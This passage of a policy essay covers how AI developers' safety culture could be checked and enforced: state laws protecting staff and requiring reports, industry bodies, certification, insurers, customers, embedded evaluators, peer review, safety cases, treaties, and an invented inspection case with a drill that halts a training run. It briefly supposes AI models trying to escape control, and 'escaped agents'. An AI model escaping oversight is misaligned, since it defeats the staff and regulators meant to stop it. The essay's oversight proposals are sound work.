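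The process that produced the principles may be more useful than their content. Rival companies have no neutral host like the NRC, but they accepted an invitation from a host that none of them controlled and agreed on a text in under three months. They could do so partly because the text places no burden on them. Ditchley stated that the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and in Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) Hassabis praises them for looking "beyond regulation". A definition with tests attached would take longer, but the same host could invite the same people back to write one.

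### Laws that protect staff or require reports

Some places already require parts of a safety culture by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that train the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous way to report, update them every month on the investigation, and inform directors and officers every quarter. These requirements are close to the illustrative draft's test for raising concerns, which requires a written answer within 30 days.

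The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who notices something odd may fall outside it, as may a contractor. The maximum fine for breaking the act's publishing and reporting rules is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company large enough to face the stricter duties. Illinois's general whistleblower law covers many more people, since it protects employees in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it doesn't require an AI company to answer them.

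New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Meeting that deadline depends on safety culture, because a company can only report incidents that its staff have told it about.

Australia may go further. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate mandatory standards for developers of the most advanced models, with a new regulator to enforce them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls his country "a first mover" in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and keep security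 controls at every stage of development. The government had not yet published a draft law, the thresholds or the size of the penalties. It also accepted a recommendation from a government review of OpenAI's breach of the health statistics portal that officials explore protections for people who report near misses.

Chinese rules deal more with how companies organise safety work than with dissent. Since 2022, companies that run recommendation algorithms in China have had to keep systems for security assessment, ethics review and emergencies, and to employ specialised staff in proportion to their size. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments that begin with setting up safety teams and ways of managing risk. A Chinese company could accept a shared element on resources fairly easily, because it already has something similar at home,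 but would find it much harder to sign a clause on telling the press about a danger.

### Industry bodies, certificates, insurers and customers

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, so it is a natural place to exchange reports of near misses. According to Faisal, the White House task force and the accord's signatories will now communicate through it. But the forum does not inspect its members. A person involved in its work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies mainly to answer public worry. 李 applies this doubt to the planned authority.

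ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, lets an outside firm certify the system an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires commitment from senior managers, clear roles, internal audits and a process for reporting concerns. Any company in any country can use it, so drafters could propose a supplement on safety culture that would reach developers in China and Europe as well as America. Its certificates have the same weakness as Responsible Care's, because an auditor can confirm that a reporting process exists without learning whether anybody dares to use it.

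Insurers could ask for that evidence if they had enough at stake, as the reactor operators' insurer did. In late 2025, several American insurers instead sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which would leave them no reason to inspect those risks. An insurer that covered damage done by escaped agents would want to know how quickly a developer's staff report strange results, and might charge less if they report them quickly.

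Large customers have more immediate influence. A hospital group or a bank could require in its contract that the developer belong to a scheme with published inspections, and that the customer may leave without penalty if the scheme suspends the developer. No single customer could carry out the inspections itself. Customers may also care more about price, so this would work best if several large ones, including governments, set the same terms.

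### How outsiders could check

Embedded evaluators, the first step proposed in Amodei's September essay, would see the most. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would make embedding compulsory for the leading developers. An evaluator who works in the building for a year can read the message in which a researcher objects to a test, attend the meeting where her manager responds, and find out a month later whether anything changed.

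A company could evade this by moving awkward conversations to personal phones or to meetings the evaluator does not know about. Evaluators might also miss problems without any evasion, because they come to like the people they eat lunch with every day, and Boeing's case shows how trust can replace checking. Evaluators should move to another company every year or so and report to someone the developer does not pay. They also need the right to talk to any employee alone.

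Peer review is cheaper and uses people who understand the work. Elon Musk has suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies should test one another's models before release. Visiting engineers could go beyond his proposal and also look at how a rival handles safety concerns, as INPO's teams do. They would notice things an accountant would miss, such as test results that arrived suspiciously soon after the manager asked for them.

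Because there are so few companies, a company that inspects another will soon be inspected itself, and two companies may quietly agree to go easy on each other. A company may also exaggerate the problems it finds at a rival. Mixed teams reduce both risks, because an engineer from Alder who wants to overlook a problem at Birch would have to persuade a specialist from an airline to overlook it too. The engineers would also need to see records of concerns without learning how the model works, which is possible for most reports but not all.

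Auditing a staff survey provides a check on the people who run it. The auditor compares the list of recipients with the payroll, confirms that managers cannot identify respondents, and recalculates the published figures. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 300 contractors who test its models. If it surveys only the employees, it can report an 80 per cent response rate after hearing from only 800 of the 1,300 people who do the work, or about 62 per cent. An auditor would easily catch this but would find it harder to prove that the company had timed the survey to follow bonuses, so an outside body should choose the date.

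A safety case would connect culture with a decision about a particular model, because it is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Wasil and colleagues divided the evidence into technical and operational kinds and listed safety culture as operational, along with information security and emergency readiness. If the argument depends on staff noticing and stopping a model that tries to escape, the developer would have to support that claim with evidence from drills, real halts and response times. A regulator who found that evidence weak could demand stronger technical safeguards, so that safety depended less on alert staff.

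The danger is that the company writes the argument already knowing the conclusion it wants. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review of the accident, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and had missed serious hazards. An AI company under pressure to launch could produce the same sort of document in good faith. A regulator can make this less likely by asking a separate team to write the case against release and reading that case first.

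Governments could also require checks by treaty. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed an agreement covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models, the developers' information security and their governance, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. A definition of safety culture would belong in the governance audit. The treaty would cover companies that decline every voluntary scheme, including Chinese companies if China joined.

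A government that wanted to protect its leading company could warn it before the inspectors came, or tell its engineers what to say. People in different countries also see very different risks in objecting, so inspectors could not simply compare survey scores on freedom to object. Records of drills and corrections would be easier to compare across countries. A treaty would take years in any case, and the companies could try out the questions in the meantime.

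None of these methods changes a company by itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need measurement standards, ways to report failed checks, a clear division of responsibilities and a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. She warned that evaluation could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise".

### One route from text to penalty

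The following example, with invented companies and numbers, shows how the steps could fit together in a voluntary scheme. Alder and Birch, the two large developers from the earlier examples, take part with Cedar, a laboratory of 12 people.

An engineering academy that receives no money from AI companies invites all three to draft a text. They start from a one-sentence definition and seven elements, and leave out launch dates so that nobody can accuse them of coordinating releases. Birch cannot think of a plausible breach of "leaders will promote openness", so the drafters delete that clause. They finish in five months, mainly because they give up on ranking the harms and instead list eight losses that count.

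A company that signs becomes an applicant, not yet a member. It publishes its own list of losses and pays three years' fees. Its chief executive also signs a contract that gives the inspectors access to staff and records and lets them publish the results. Members will have to give six months' notice before leaving, and inspections will continue during that time.

The academy then hires a survey firm. Of Birch's 900 staff, 648 (72 per cent) respond. One question asks whether the last safety concern the respondent knew about received a written answer. Across the company, 81 per cent of respondents say yes. Of the 40 safety staff, 30 respond, and only 12 of them (40 per cent) say yes. Birch doesn't fail because of this result, since the safety staff may know about more concerns, but the inspectors now know where to look first. Cedar is too small for an anonymous survey, so an interviewer talks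 to all 12 people there and reports only what several of them mentioned.

Three months later, five inspectors spend a week at Birch. Two are engineers from Alder, two are professional auditors and one used to investigate accidents for an airline. Birch's file contains 60 safety concerns from the past year. The team picks ten at random and finds that three went unanswered for more than 30 days. It then reads the other 50 and finds 12 more late answers, making 15 in all. A random sample of ten had only about a 4 per cent chance of missing all 15. Eleven of the 15 concern one product, whose manager had been answering objections to it himself.

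On the fourth day, the inspectors arrange a drill without telling that manager. A junior engineer asks for a halt to a training run, and the log shows that it stops within six minutes. Forty minutes later, the manager restarts it, having looked at the engineer's graph and thought it was fine. He may be right, but the restart breaches the text Birch signed because he wrote nothing down and is on the product team.

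Birch gets two weeks to mark trade secrets it wants cut from the inspectors' report, and the academy's lawyer decides which cuts to allow. The academy then publishes the findings with Birch's reply beside them. The inspectors found failures on raising concerns and on stopping work, and none on the other five elements. The academy gives no overall grade, because a good score for resources should not make up for a manager who restarts a halted run.

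Birch has 30 days to propose a correction. It gives the job of answering concerns to a group outside the product division and changes the manager's bonus, which had depended partly on his launch date. It does not dismiss him, because he had acted openly and the company had never trained him in the new rule. The inspectors return after three months, read all 24 new reports and find that one answer was two days late. In a second drill, the run stays stopped until someone outside the team has explained in writing why it can resume, and the academy publishes that too.

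If Birch had refused, the academy would have suspended it and told the customers whose contracts mention the scheme. It would also have sent the findings to the EU's AI Office, which could ask for documents if the findings cast doubt on Birch's risk assessments. Birch might still leave. It would then face six more months of inspections and some difficult conversations with customers, but if they stayed, the academy could do nothing else.
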